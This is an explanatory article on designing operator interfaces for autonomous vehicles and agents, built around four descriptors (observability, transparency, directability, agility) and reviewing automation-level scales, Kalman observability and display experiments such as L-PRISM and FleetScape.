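# Designing operator interfaces for autonomous systems with four agent descriptors: observability, transparency, directability and agility

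## Why agent developers and interface designers need a shared vocabulary

Designing an interface for an autonomous system means deciding what its operators can see of it and what they can make it do. Agent developers and interface designers share this work. The developers write the software that plans routes, steers vehicles or chooses among options, and the designers build the screens, alerts and controls that operators use to follow and instruct that software. The two groups often use the same words for different things, and operators end up unable to see or change what they need to. To address this, a team working for the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed four shared descriptors of an agent in 2015 (observability, transparency, directability and agility), each with five levels.

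The team's first worked example is an autonomous ground vehicle that finds its own way across a road network. Its operator can only click on a destination on a map, and has no way to enter that a road is blocked or that the vehicle should visit two other places first. The developers knew their algorithm and the basic requirement to reach the target, and the interface designers knew that the vehicle could get there. Nobody had asked whether the route planner could accept anything besides a destination, and the developers had built it so that it could not. Once the designers ask, the developers switch to another routing method that lets the operator enter both blocked roads and extra stops, though it calculates routes somewhat more slowly.

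In this field, an agent is software that chooses actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Many agents drive vehicles, but a program that only draws up flight schedules is also an agent. The operator is the person who supervises, instructs or overrides the agent during use. The human-machine interface (HMI) is the set of displays, alerts and controls through which the two exchange information and instructions.

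The operator's role in such an arrangement is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined it as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes" in systems that otherwise run automatically. The term likens the operator to a manager, who gives staff their tasks, hears back from them and makes changes when the work goes off course. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) describes a prototype control station where a single operator directs a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through high-level commands, while software assigns the vehicles and plans their routes. The operator has no steering wheel to feel and often no direct view of the vehicle, and so knows only what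 the HMI presents and can change only what it provides controls for.

### Where the four descriptors came from

Hooper, Duffy and colleagues (2015) presented the descriptors in *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog between Autonomous Agent Developers and Human-Machine Interface Designers*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Daylond Hooper, Jeffrey Duffy and Thomas Hughes worked for Infoscitex, an Ohio contractor, and their coauthor Gloria Calhoun worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which paid for the study. The study was part of a research initiative that aimed in the long term to let future Air Force operations use advanced agents and advanced interfaces together. The team reviewed several techniques for building agents and considered what each would allow or rule out in an interface.

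Agent developers, HMI designers, the Department of Defense and other communities involved seldom used the same terms for agents. When they did share a term, they meant different things by it. Because developers and designers lacked a common understanding, HMI designers lost touch with the people building the technology their interfaces had to support.

Researchers may also disagree about what these terms mean, even within the same discipline. Some writers on human factors use "observability" for a display that reveals a machine's reasoning, which Hooper and colleagues class as transparency. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, uses "directability" in its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) to cover both setting objectives and adapting to the unexpected. Hooper and colleagues use "directability" only for setting objectives and call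 adapting to the unexpected "agility". They found many near-synonyms for agility in official documents, including robustness, flexibility and resilience, and some authors who wrote instead about its opposite, brittleness.

Hooper and colleagues give no count of how often such mismatches occur. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) later made one for the word "autonomy" in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. Of 500 research papers with that or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords, 238 used it only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", and only 98 defined it explicitly. They also cite two studies with opposite results: greater autonomy raised people's trust in a robot in one and lowered it in the other. They attribute the difference to the first study measuring how little a human intervened and the second measuring the robot's mental abilities. All 500 papers are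 academic, and project teams who sit in the same building may do better, but the count independently supports a complaint that Hooper and colleagues made in 2015 mostly from experience.

When HMI designers and agent developers misunderstand each other, the designers ask for features that the developers consider difficult or impossible, and the developers, not knowing what operators will want, build agents that make no provision for it. Hooper and colleagues describe a sense-and-avoid agent, software that steers unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic, whose developers had assumed it would never need an HMI. The laboratory later wanted operators to be able to adjust the minimum separation between aircraft and choose which avoidance rules the agent could break. By then, the team judged that adding these controls would be very difficult and slow, although the developers could have made the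 settings adjustable at the start.

HMI designers can use the descriptors to tell developers what operators will need from the agent, and developers can use them to explain what the agent can and cannot support. In the route planner example, the designers ask for agility and directability to be raised to Limited or Moderate, with the other two ratings left unchanged as far as possible. This request is far from a specification, but developers can tell from it what kind of rework the designers have in mind. Hooper and colleagues chose terms that HMI designers already knew, so developers have more of the vocabulary to learn.

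The four descriptors are:

- Observability is how far an operator can determine what the agent has done, is doing and will soon do.
- Transparency is how far the agent provides information on why or how it reached its current state.
- Directability is how far an outside party, usually the operator, can change the agent's operation to get a specific result.
- Agility is how well the agent responds to new inputs within the time the task allows.

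Each descriptor has five levels: None, Minimal, Limited, Moderate and Complete, except that the top level for agility is High. An agent's rating is a profile of four levels, one for each descriptor. The original route planner rates well on observability and transparency but None on directability and agility, so an operator can easily follow and understand it but can hardly influence it.

Some earlier schemes classify robot teams by how they communicate or divide tasks, and others classify interfaces by how people use them. Hooper and colleagues add descriptors that rate the agent on the qualities that matter to the designer of its interface. They do not intend these descriptors to replace the earlier schemes.

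### What a rating applies to

A rating means little without the setting it was given for. Hooper and colleagues warn that an agent may be highly agile in one domain and not in another, and that an agent built for one kind of work may lose any of its ratings when it is moved to another kind. For example, how quickly an agent must respond to count as agile depends on the operator, the environment and the system. A planner that takes ten seconds to find a new road route may be fast enough for a supply truck, but software that steers one aircraft clear of another must respond much faster.

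The developer and the designer need to agree on the features of the domain that affect the ratings, but not on the domain's exact boundary. For ground routing, these features might include how often roads close without notice and how long the vehicle can wait for a new plan. Recording them next to the rating is sensible because whoever reuses the agent next will probably see only the rating.

An agent's directability can vary by function as well as by domain. After the rework, Hooper and colleagues give their route planner Complete directability for the places it visits, but only Limited directability for the roads it avoids. A designer who had read only that the planner's directability was Complete would have designed the wrong controls.

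Even when two people agree on the domain and function, they can interpret the same level differently. One may call an agent completely transparent because everyone knows that it will avoid obstacles in its path, while another will not call it that until they know which algorithm it uses to avoid them. Observability is open to the same confusion. A developer may tell a designer that an obstacle-avoidance technique cannot be completely observable because no screen could show its vector fields (the grid of directional pushes from which the software works out its path). But the designer may consider the agent fully observable if the operator can see where it is heading. If they discussed only the level, the designer would drop a display that the developer could easily have supported. Hooper and colleagues accept that the ratings are not truly objective, but expect them to improve the conversation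 anyway. The obstacle-avoidance case suggests that this depends on both sides saying what the operator needs to see and using the level as a summary of that.

### Why a level of autonomy is not enough

Engineers had a vocabulary for autonomous systems long before 2015, and much of it consisted of levels of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines, introduced a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Its best-known descendant is the car automation scale from the standards body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

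Such a ladder ranks machines by how much they do without a person, but the designer of a display needs other facts. The ladder would put the route planner on the same rung, or very near it, before and after the rework, because the vehicle drives itself to its destination in both versions. Yet the first version needs a map that registers a click, and the second needs some way to mark roads as blocked and to put stops in order.

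The Defense Science Board had taken a harsher view three years earlier. Its task force reviewed many of the Pentagon's own studies on levels of autonomy, found them unhelpful for design, and advised the Department of Defense to stop debating how to define the levels. The task force objected partly because the levels focus attention on the computer, when results depend on how the computer and operator work together. It also objected because a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and people and computers may divide each one differently. An aircraft that holds its course by itself while a person aims its camera operates at more than one level of autonomy at once, and the division may change when it comes in to land.

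The task force put much of the blame on later readers of Sheridan's scale. Sheridan meant the levels to describe how human and machine were interacting at a given time in a mission, but the military services turned them into roadmaps, with each level a harder milestone than the last. Programmes that followed these roadmaps concentrated on sophisticated machine functions and neglected the interfaces and tools that show operators and commanders whether the system is pursuing the mission's priorities. The task force wrote that people do not trust the system without those interfaces and tools.

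The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework that examines a design from three angles. The first is the user's place in the chain of command, since a vehicle's pilot, a section leader and a mission commander need help with different decisions. The second is the phase of the mission, from planning and take-off through to landing. The third is a set of five trade-offs that any added autonomy affects, whether or not the designers notice. One of these is between optimal performance and resilience, because an algorithm that gives the best answer in situations its designers modelled can leave the whole system brittle in others.

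The framework helps a programme decide where autonomy belongs and what trade-offs it will bring elsewhere. The four descriptors are useful for describing what a given operator can see or change, which the framework does not cover in detail. Hooper and colleagues cite the Board's report repeatedly and borrow from its vocabulary. They do not present their taxonomy as a replacement for levels of autonomy, and they write in passing of adjusting directability to "the desired level of autonomy".

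*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) agrees with the Board and extends its argument. The agreement is only limited independent support, because David Woods, one of the article's four authors, is listed as a member of the task force in a briefing by its two chairs, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012). The article adds that "autonomy" mixes at least two properties: self-sufficiency, meaning that a machine can manage a task unaided, and self-directedness, meaning that people leave it free to do so. A single scale therefore has no good place for a machine that has more of one than the other. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because a mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers managed them closely from Earth. A machine with the opposite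 mix, free to act but not competent, encourages people to trust it too much.

Bradshaw and colleagues then observe that designers can balance the two properties well and still produce a system that people struggle to work with, because nobody can tell what the machine is doing, why, or when it will finish. These are questions of observability and transparency, and knowing a machine's level of autonomy is not enough to answer them.

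Several airlines wrote fixed levels of automation into their cockpit policies and later dropped them, according to a 2013 report by a US aviation working group that Jamieson and Skraaning quote in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations, and these airlines concluded from experience that the single hierarchy in their policy did not exist. They rewrote the policy to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also report that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is better evidence than the workshop anecdote because they had trained crews on the levels and used them in service.

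The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), also written for the 711th Human Performance Wing, supports David Kaber and Mica Endsley's defense of levels of automation. They argue that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by setting out how people and machines can share control of a function, and give researchers a systematic way to study how automation affects operators. In their view, someone has to decide how much of each function to automate, whatever the decision is called. They also argue that the level can change during a mission, which answers part of the Board's complaint about rigid use of the levels.

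The research on operators is the strongest part of this case because it has consequences for displays. It focuses on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The National Academies committee concludes that automation which carries out an entire function, from gathering data to acting on it, leaves people least aware of what is going on and worst placed to take over when it fails. A designer who knows that an agent will work at that level therefore knows to provide a way to catch the operator's attention and rebuild their understanding quickly, though the level does not determine how to do so.

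Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the findings carry over to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the main statistical review used anyone other than students. They examined routine performance of the main task in those four and in their own experiment, which put licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. In three of the five experiments, performance had no correlation with the degree of automation. In one it improved as automation increased, and in another, a study by Calhoun and others of routing for unmanned aircraft, it got worse. Five experiments with such different tasks cannot show that levels of automation never predict performance, and Jamieson and Skraaning allow that they may predict it well in simple work. But a designer would be unwise to rely on them for a control room or a military operations centre.

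In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, a talk that followed this dispute, Kaber (2019) reasonably suggests using the original scales of automation levels at the concept stage of a project, when a team is working out which functions people and machines could each take on, and other methods for the detailed design. On that view, a project might well assign a level to each function early on, then use the descriptors when developers and designers work on particular displays and controls.

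Meanwhile, people who build and regulate AI agents based on language models have also started using the ladder. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which shifts from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to sort an organisation's agents by risk, with stricter governance for the higher levels. A ranking suits that purpose because a regulator or risk officer has to set a threshold.

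The scale by Feng and colleagues is also more useful to a designer than its predecessors because it includes the controls that go with each level. At Level 2, the user can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time. At Level 3, the agent leads, and the user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. However, each level combines features that a designer might want to choose separately. An agent could plan and work alone for hours, as at Level 3, and still let its user take over at any moment, as at Level 2. The four descriptors can record that combination because directability is rated separately.

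The new scales have not settled the vocabulary either. Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for the user of a Level 1 agent, who does most of the planning, whereas in the Air Force work an operator may supervise a vehicle that plans for itself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets their levels beside an older scale that also includes a consultant and a collaborator, but there the words describe the AI rather than the user. A Level 3 agent on the older scale is an equal collaborator, while on the scale by Feng and colleagues it leads the work and consults the user. A designer who hears only that an agent is "Level 3" therefore cannot tell which of the two to design for.

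## Observability: what the operator can see of the agent's state

Observability began as a term in control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and processes. Kalman introduced it in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* for the problem of working out a system's unmeasurable variables from its measurable ones. The paper distinguishes a system's state, the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict its later behaviour, from its outputs, the quantities that can be measured directly, such as the speed of a car. A system is observable if its exact state can be worked out from measurements of its outputs over a finite time.

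Hooper and colleagues based their descriptor on this definition, which comes with a strict mathematical test, but loosened it to suit an operator at a screen.

### Kalman's test, applied to a vehicle on a road

The test applies to systems whose state changes by a fixed linear rule. A list of n numbers, x(k), describes the state at step k. The next state is x(k+1) = Ax(k), where the matrix A (a square table of numbers) represents the rule. The measurements at each step are y(k) = Cx(k), where the matrix C specifies what the sensors measure. Starting at step 0, the successive measurements are therefore Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0), and so on.

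In *Observability and state estimation*, a set of Stanford University lecture notes, Lall stacks C, CA, and so on through CA^(n−1) into a single matrix. An observer can recover the starting state if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning that it has n rows, none of which is a linear combination of the others. Readings after the nth are combinations of earlier ones, so they cannot help if the first n are not enough. The operator's commands do not affect whether the state can be recovered, because an observer who knows the commands can subtract their effect.

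For example, a vehicle drives along a straight road at constant speed and reports once a second. Its state is two numbers, position and velocity, so n is 2. Each second the position increases by the velocity and the velocity stays the same, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

If the vehicle reports its position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the vehicle is observable. An observer who reads 100 metres and then 112 metres a second later knows that the vehicle is travelling at 12 metres per second, even though no sensor measured its velocity.

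If the vehicle reports its velocity instead, C is (0, 1) and CA is also (0, 1). The second row repeats the first, so the rank is 1. The observer reads 12 metres per second every time, wherever the vehicle started. Adding up the readings gives the distance travelled, but the observer must get the starting point from another source. Lall's notes make the general point that no processing of the readings can supply the missing information.

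Real sensors are noisy, so even in control theory observability is partly a matter of degree. If each position reading may be off by a metre in either direction, a velocity calculated from two readings taken one second apart can be wrong by 2 metres per second, but by only 0.2 if the readings are ten seconds apart. Lall calculates the region of states consistent with a set of noisy readings and uses it to measure how observable the state is. In one example, four sensors measure the range to a moving particle once a second, and Lall asks how long an observer must watch to predict its position ten seconds ahead to a given accuracy. Operators of real vehicles often want to know much the same thing.

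### From recoverable to understandable

In Kalman's definition, a system is observable "if" an observer can determine its state. Hooper and colleagues first turned this yes-or-no property into a graded one, the "level to which" an observer can determine the state. They then restated the definition in terms of an observer's ability to understand what the agent has done, is doing or will do soon.

To understand the system, an operator needs more from a display than the rank test requires, because the test assumes perfect memory and exact knowledge of A and C, and an operator has neither. For example, a table that updates ten vehicles' positions every second passes the test for all ten velocities, but nobody can do ten subtractions a second. The operator needs an arrow on each vehicle showing its speed and direction. Similarly, someone who knows the state and the rule can calculate what the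 system will do next, but an operator needs to see the planned route on the map.

In other respects, an operator needs less than Kalman's test requires. With the obstacle-avoidance software described earlier, for example, the operator may only need to see where the vehicle is heading.

An agent's behaviour may not reveal all of its state. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable. Agents are rarely linear systems, but a similar problem arises with them. For example, a delivery vehicle may already have chosen the stop after next, but an operator watching it cannot discover that choice until it affects the vehicle's driving. For the operator to know sooner, the developer has to make the vehicle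 report the choice.

The looser definition is better suited to interface design, but it has no equivalent of the rank test, which produces the same result for any engineer who applies it to the same model. People who rate an agent's observability first have to agree on what its operator needs to understand.

### What each level lets a display offer

Hooper and colleagues define the levels by what the agent can show and do not list display features for them. For a vehicle making deliveries, the levels might translate as follows:

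- None: the agent gives its outputs and nothing that helps the operator understand what it has done, is doing or will do. A display can report a finished delivery but cannot follow the work.
- Minimal: the agent shows part of what it is doing, and watching for longer reveals no more. A display can offer a partial current state, such as the word "driving", with nothing behind it to open.
- Limited: the agent shows what it is doing and answers requests for more, though the operator may need several observations. A display can add state on request, so that clicking on the vehicle brings up its load and current stop.
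- Moderate: the agent provides enough for an operator to understand its state completely over a series of observations. A display should now keep a history, such as a trail on the map and a log of stops, or the operator will have to remember the earlier observations.
- Complete: the agent can show its complete state. A display can present the vehicle's position, current task and remaining stops together, without the operator having to piece them together over time.

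This scheme does not clearly cover an agent's planned next steps. The definition of observability includes what the agent will do soon, but the descriptions of the levels above None mention only its state and what it is doing. In Kalman's sense, a planning agent's state includes its plan, because nobody could predict its behaviour without it. But a developer who thinks of state as position, speed and fuel might call an agent Complete even if it does not show its next turn. Designers should therefore ask for planned steps explicitly.

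An agent with complete observability may show its internal workings, but it doesn't have to. Hooper and colleagues advise designers who need this level of observability to tell developers before work begins. They also expect it to raise transparency, since an operator who sees more of an agent's state can usually work out more of its reasons.

Their two example agents show how hard it is to apply the levels consistently. They rate the sense-and-avoid agent Limited because it can display its trajectories, but those trajectories show hysteresis, meaning they depend on earlier inputs as well as present ones. Two identical traffic pictures can therefore produce different trajectories, and the operator cannot see the history that explains the difference. This rating uses the descriptor well. They rate the route planner Moderate because its measure of distance is simple to understand, but that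 concerns how the planner chooses routes, which by their own definitions belongs under transparency.

Some agents also discard information that a display would need. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found this in a language for programming agents that represent their own beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent written in the language drops a task once it has succeeded or failed, and keeps no record of which. A display therefore could not show the operator whether a drone had retrieved a package or failed to. Archibald and colleagues changed the language so that each task is labelled pending, active, success or failure.

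Archibald and colleagues also gave each task a progress figure by dividing the number of steps taken by the number in the agent's current plan. For example, an agent three steps into a four-step plan is 75% complete. If that step fails and the agent switches to a five-step plan, the figure drops to 40%. The drop is informative, but the figure can mislead because it counts receiving the task and choosing a plan as steps, so the agent at 40% has not yet carried out any action in its new plan. They wanted to help a person judge how long a drone would take to finish a survey, but a count of steps cannot do that when one step is take-off and the next is a long flight. They used software to verify that the labels and figures were correct in a drone example, but did not test whether people found them useful.

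### Testing a display that showed more

The Air Force Research Laboratory ran such a test with people. *Supervisory Control State Diagrams to Depict Autonomous Activity* (Patzek, Rothwell and colleagues, 2013) proposed a display for agents that choose their own tasks, because a map does not show which goal a vehicle is pursuing. The display, called Layered Pattern Recognizable Interfaces for State Machines (L-PRISM), presents the agent's activity as nested diagrams, with mission goals and tasks in the top layer and sub-tasks and states below. Arrows between states represent the conditions for moving from one to the next. Each task's diagram has a different shape so that the operator can recognise it at a glance. A timeline lets the operator go back through past events and open the related images, video, audio and messages.

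*Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that compared a control station with the new displays to the same station without them. Thomas Hughes and Daylond Hooper, who both worked on the four descriptors, co-wrote the report.

The first experiment was about road monitoring. Drones patrolled a road network and collected readings from radar sensors on the ground, then used them to search for an intruding vehicle. The team added two features to the map alongside L-PRISM:

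- Each sensor's symbol was white if the drone had no information from it, blue if it had information but no detection, and red if there had been a detection. A new detection filled the symbol with colour, and the filling faded to an outline as the detection aged.
- Red shading on the roads showed where the intruder might be. The software calculated a probability for each stretch of road, and drew the likelier stretches thicker and more opaque.

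Hughes and colleagues expected the new displays to improve situation awareness and performance and to reduce workload. They expected the largest benefit when communication with the drones was limited, since the operator would then have the most to catch up on. They measured situation awareness partly with SAGAT, a standard method in which researchers freeze the simulation and question participants about what is happening. The displays had no effect on SAGAT scores, workload ratings or the time taken to capture the intruder. Workload did fall when participants lost the long-range link carrying the drones' sensor data. Participants made little use of the timeline. Trials also varied in length, which left gaps in the SAGAT and capture data.

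The second experiment used a combat search and rescue mission, in which drones located a stranded soldier and then supported a ground convoy sent to collect him. To make the agents' behaviour more complex, the team gave the drones four more tasks, such as circling over the convoy and scouting alternative routes. They scripted the drones' behaviour, so participants could watch but not intervene. Each scenario contained two or three faults for participants to report aloud, such as low fuel, a drone off course, a drone entering a no-fly zone or a mechanical warning. Only some faults triggered an alert on the map display. The new displays again had no effect on situation awareness or workload, or on how many faults participants detected.

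Hughes and colleagues suspect that the scenarios were too predictable. The second experiment had more drones and tasks, but events always followed the same order, with the search before the convoy's departure, so participants could keep track without the diagrams. The team also suggests that watching became the participants' whole job, which may have raised their awareness regardless of the display. They recommend another study with more uncertainty and more interaction between operator and drones.

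A simpler explanation is that the operators did not need the information. Participants in the first experiment said that the task was easy enough to follow without the diagrams, and some in the second said that L-PRISM gave them more information than the task required. The two explanations overlap, because people need less information about events they can predict. But if predictability was the problem, the same display should be useful in a harder scenario, whereas if operators did not need the information, a harder scenario would help only if it required decisions that depend on what the diagrams show.

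The second experiment supports the simpler explanation. Participants had no decisions to make about the drones, and the faults they were looking for had little to do with the diagrams. Before the team added anything, the control station already had a map that showed when a drone was off course and a status panel that showed when fuel was low. Knowing which sub-task a drone was performing would seldom have helped, and more uncertainty alone would not have changed that.

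Neither experiment proves that L-PRISM is useless. Hughes and colleagues do not report how many people took part, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. They also tested the diagrams, sensor symbols and road shading as a package, so the results don't show whether, for example, the symbols helped while the diagrams distracted. Still, anyone who proposes to fill a second screen with an agent's internal states now needs to show that it helps.

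### Later studies of operators with several vehicles

NASA researchers obtained a similar result with a different kind of display. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each manage four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The pilots used a modified version of the control station used for L-PRISM. In half the trials, they also had a software assistant that scored the risk to the mission from 0 to 100, plotted the last four minutes of scores and recommended a response once the score reached 50. Pilots could ask it why the risk had changed. In some trials one drone's battery drained too fast, and in others worsening weather affected all four drones.

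The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, although pilots seemed to prefer having it. Average workload was about 21 with the assistant and 22 without it, and situation awareness was about 27 out of a possible 46 in both cases. Ten pilots are too few to reveal a small effect, and Dulchinos and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. The low workload is more instructive, because pilots who were coping comfortably with four drones had little need of a risk score, just as the Air Force participants had little need of state diagrams.

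A recent study pushed operators to the point where they struggled. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed-reality headset that shows the operator a three-dimensional miniature of a city, marked with the drones, their routes and their progress. Six experienced pilots supervised simulated building inspections with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times to question the pilots.

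| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of the drones dropped sharply as the fleet grew from 5 to 10, while their awareness of the mission held up better. They also worked differently with larger fleets. One pilot said that with a small fleet he could plan which buildings to finish first, but with a large one his priority was to keep the drones safe. He took over only when the autopilot could not solve a problem. Another ran through a mental checklist of coverage, alarms and batteries. An operator who works like this with 15 drones wants to know which one needs help and why it has stopped, and has little time for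 the rest.

These figures come from only six people. The number of location errors also rose with fleet size, so pilots had more errors to notice as well as more drones to watch. The drop in output per drone is hard to interpret too, because fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points on average, and some may have been running out of work. Most importantly, Xu and colleagues did not compare the miniature city with an ordinary display, so the study shows how awareness changed with fleet size on this interface but not whether the interface improved awareness.

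The pilots' comments are more useful for deciding what to display. One pilot turned off the point cloud showing scanned surfaces because it cluttered the view. Another confused the cloud with the planned inspection points. He also wanted to know in advance where each drone would go and which surface would come first, so he would know where to direct his attention. When a drone lost its satellite position, its marker on the miniature became unreliable, so pilots used it only as a rough guide and steered by the camera.

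### Showing what a decision depends on

The evidence suggests that designers should show the state a decision depends on, along with its age and uncertainty. The recommendation to show state that matters to the decision follows from the Air Force and NASA displays, which did not help people who had no use for the extra information. Showing age and uncertainty has less experimental support. The L-PRISM experiments used fading symbols and shaded roads to show them, and nobody performed better with these displays. The case for including both comes from how errors grow.

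If the vehicle in the earlier straight-road example lost contact after reporting its position to within 5 metres and its velocity to within 1 metre per second, its estimated position could be wrong by 65 metres a minute later. A symbol that keeps moving smoothly along the road doesn't show this uncertainty, so an operator might direct the vehicle to a turning it has already passed. A label with the time of the last report and a bar that lengthens along the road to show the range of possible positions would prevent this mistake. The bar clutters the display if the operator has no such decision to make.

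To apply the rule, a designer can list the operator's decisions and write down what each one requires. An operator deciding whether to send a supply truck round a blocked road needs to know where the truck is, how old the position report is and which junction the truck plans to take next. The designer should also ask how old or uncertain the position can be before the decision changes. An error of 65 metres hardly matters if the next junction is 5 kilometres away, but if it is 50 metres away, the operator needs a fresh report before deciding.

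No list of decisions will be complete, and in an emergency the operator may need information that the designer left off the screen. This is a reason to make the agent more observable than the default display requires. FleetScape shows full detail for the drone the operator has selected and simple markers for the others. A designer can likewise leave an agent's history and less important states off the main screen but make them available on request, if the developers have built the agent to record and report them.

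## Transparency: what the operator can learn about the agent's reasons

An interface can let an operator observe an agent's actions without being transparent about the reasons for them. Suppose an unmanned aircraft on a straight course turns right to avoid another aircraft. The operator's map shows the turn and the path planned by the sense-and-avoid software, but not the rule that caused the turn. The software may have turned because the other aircraft had the right of way, or because the two would have passed closer than the minimum separation, and the track on the map could look the same in both cases.

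The operator needs to know which rule caused the turn before changing anything. If it was the separation limit, and that limit is too cautious for the mission, lowering it will prevent another turn like it. If it was the right-of-way rule, lowering the limit will make no difference.

Transparency covers both why an agent acts and how it works out what to do. For the aircraft, the right-of-way rule explains why it turned, and the calculation explains how it arrived at a turn of, say, 30 degrees rather than 20. During a flight, an operator will usually want to know why, while an engineer investigating a near miss will want to know both.

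### What the five levels measure

Hooper and colleagues define the levels of transparency as follows:

- None: the agent takes inputs and produces an output, with no straightforward indication of how or why.
- Minimal: the operator cannot observe the agent's state, and has only a limited understanding that comes from general knowledge of the underlying system.
- Limited: the operator can work out why and how the agent reached its state by observing it and knowing its underlying mechanisms, but some elements may produce unexpected results.
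- Moderate: the operator can work this out in the same way, without the proviso about unexpected results.
- Complete: the agent can make its internal computations available, so that a user can understand how and why it behaves as it does.

The sense-and-avoid agent is rated Moderate for transparency because an operator can fairly easily relate the sensor input to the resulting path. The original route planner is rated Complete because it always takes the shortest route, so its choice is easy to understand.

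These levels describe the operator as well as the agent. Two agents with identical displays could be rated None and Minimal only because their operators know different things. A two-day course on the underlying system could raise the rating without any change to the software. Training also matters at Moderate, since an operator who has never learned the right-of-way rules cannot work out why the aircraft turned. A rating is more useful if it includes the operator's assumed training, as in "Moderate for operators trained on the avoidance rules". A label reading "right of way" is enough for those operators, but others would need the rule spelled out.

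The levels also mix transparency with predictability, which is how reliably others can anticipate the agent's actions when planning their own. Hooper and colleagues write that one can view transparency as a measure of how likely the agent is to act as expected, and the only difference between their Limited and Moderate levels is whether there are unexpected results. But an agent can have one property without the other. If a delivery vehicle stops for ten minutes every day at noon, anyone who has watched it for a week can plan around the stop without knowing the reason for it. Conversely, if a planner picks at random between two equally short routes, the reason for its choice is clear, but nobody can predict which route it will take. An operator who only has to keep other vehicles out of the way needs predictability, while one who may have to overrule the agent needs to know its reasons. Developers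 and designers would do better to record the two separately.

### The three-level model of agent transparency

Most experiments on transparency use a different scheme, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, published at the US Army Research Laboratory a year before the four descriptors. The model, usually shortened to SAT, sets out what an agent should tell its operator. Its three levels match the three parts of situation awareness:

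- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans, which help the operator perceive what it is doing.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, which help the operator understand its behaviour.
- Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions, which help the operator anticipate what comes next.

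In Hooper and colleagues' terms, Level 1 is mostly observability and Level 2 is transparency. Level 3 overlaps with observability where it shows what the agent will do soon, but none of the four descriptors clearly covers how well the agent expects its plan to work. Because all three levels count as transparency in the model, readers of an experiment based on it have to check which information the researchers added to the display.

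Suppose an operator has to search a harbour, and the agent can send either of two drones. Its recommendation might read as follows:

- At Level 1: "Recommended: Drone 3 by the coastal route. Alternative: Drone 5 by the inland route."
- Level 2 adds: "Drone 3 ranks first because arrival time has the most weight in this mission and its route is shorter. Factors considered: distance, wind, fuel, no-fly zones."
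- Level 3 adds: "Expected arrival: Drone 3 in 9 minutes, Drone 5 in 13. The coastal wind forecast is two hours old. A stronger headwind could delay Drone 3 by up to 5 minutes."

If an operator has just learned that someone is watching the coast, they can see from Level 2 that the agent did not consider the risk of detection, and can choose Drone 5. With only Level 1, they would have to guess whether the agent had considered that risk. Level 3 shows that the ranking could easily change, because after a full delay Drone 3 would arrive a minute later than Drone 5.

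### Experiments on choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested displays of this kind. Students played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent offered a top recommendation and a second plan for each mission. Every participant completed eight missions with Level 1 information, eight with Levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the top recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

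With all three levels, participants were best at accepting the agent's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable, and neither workload nor response time increased. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses.

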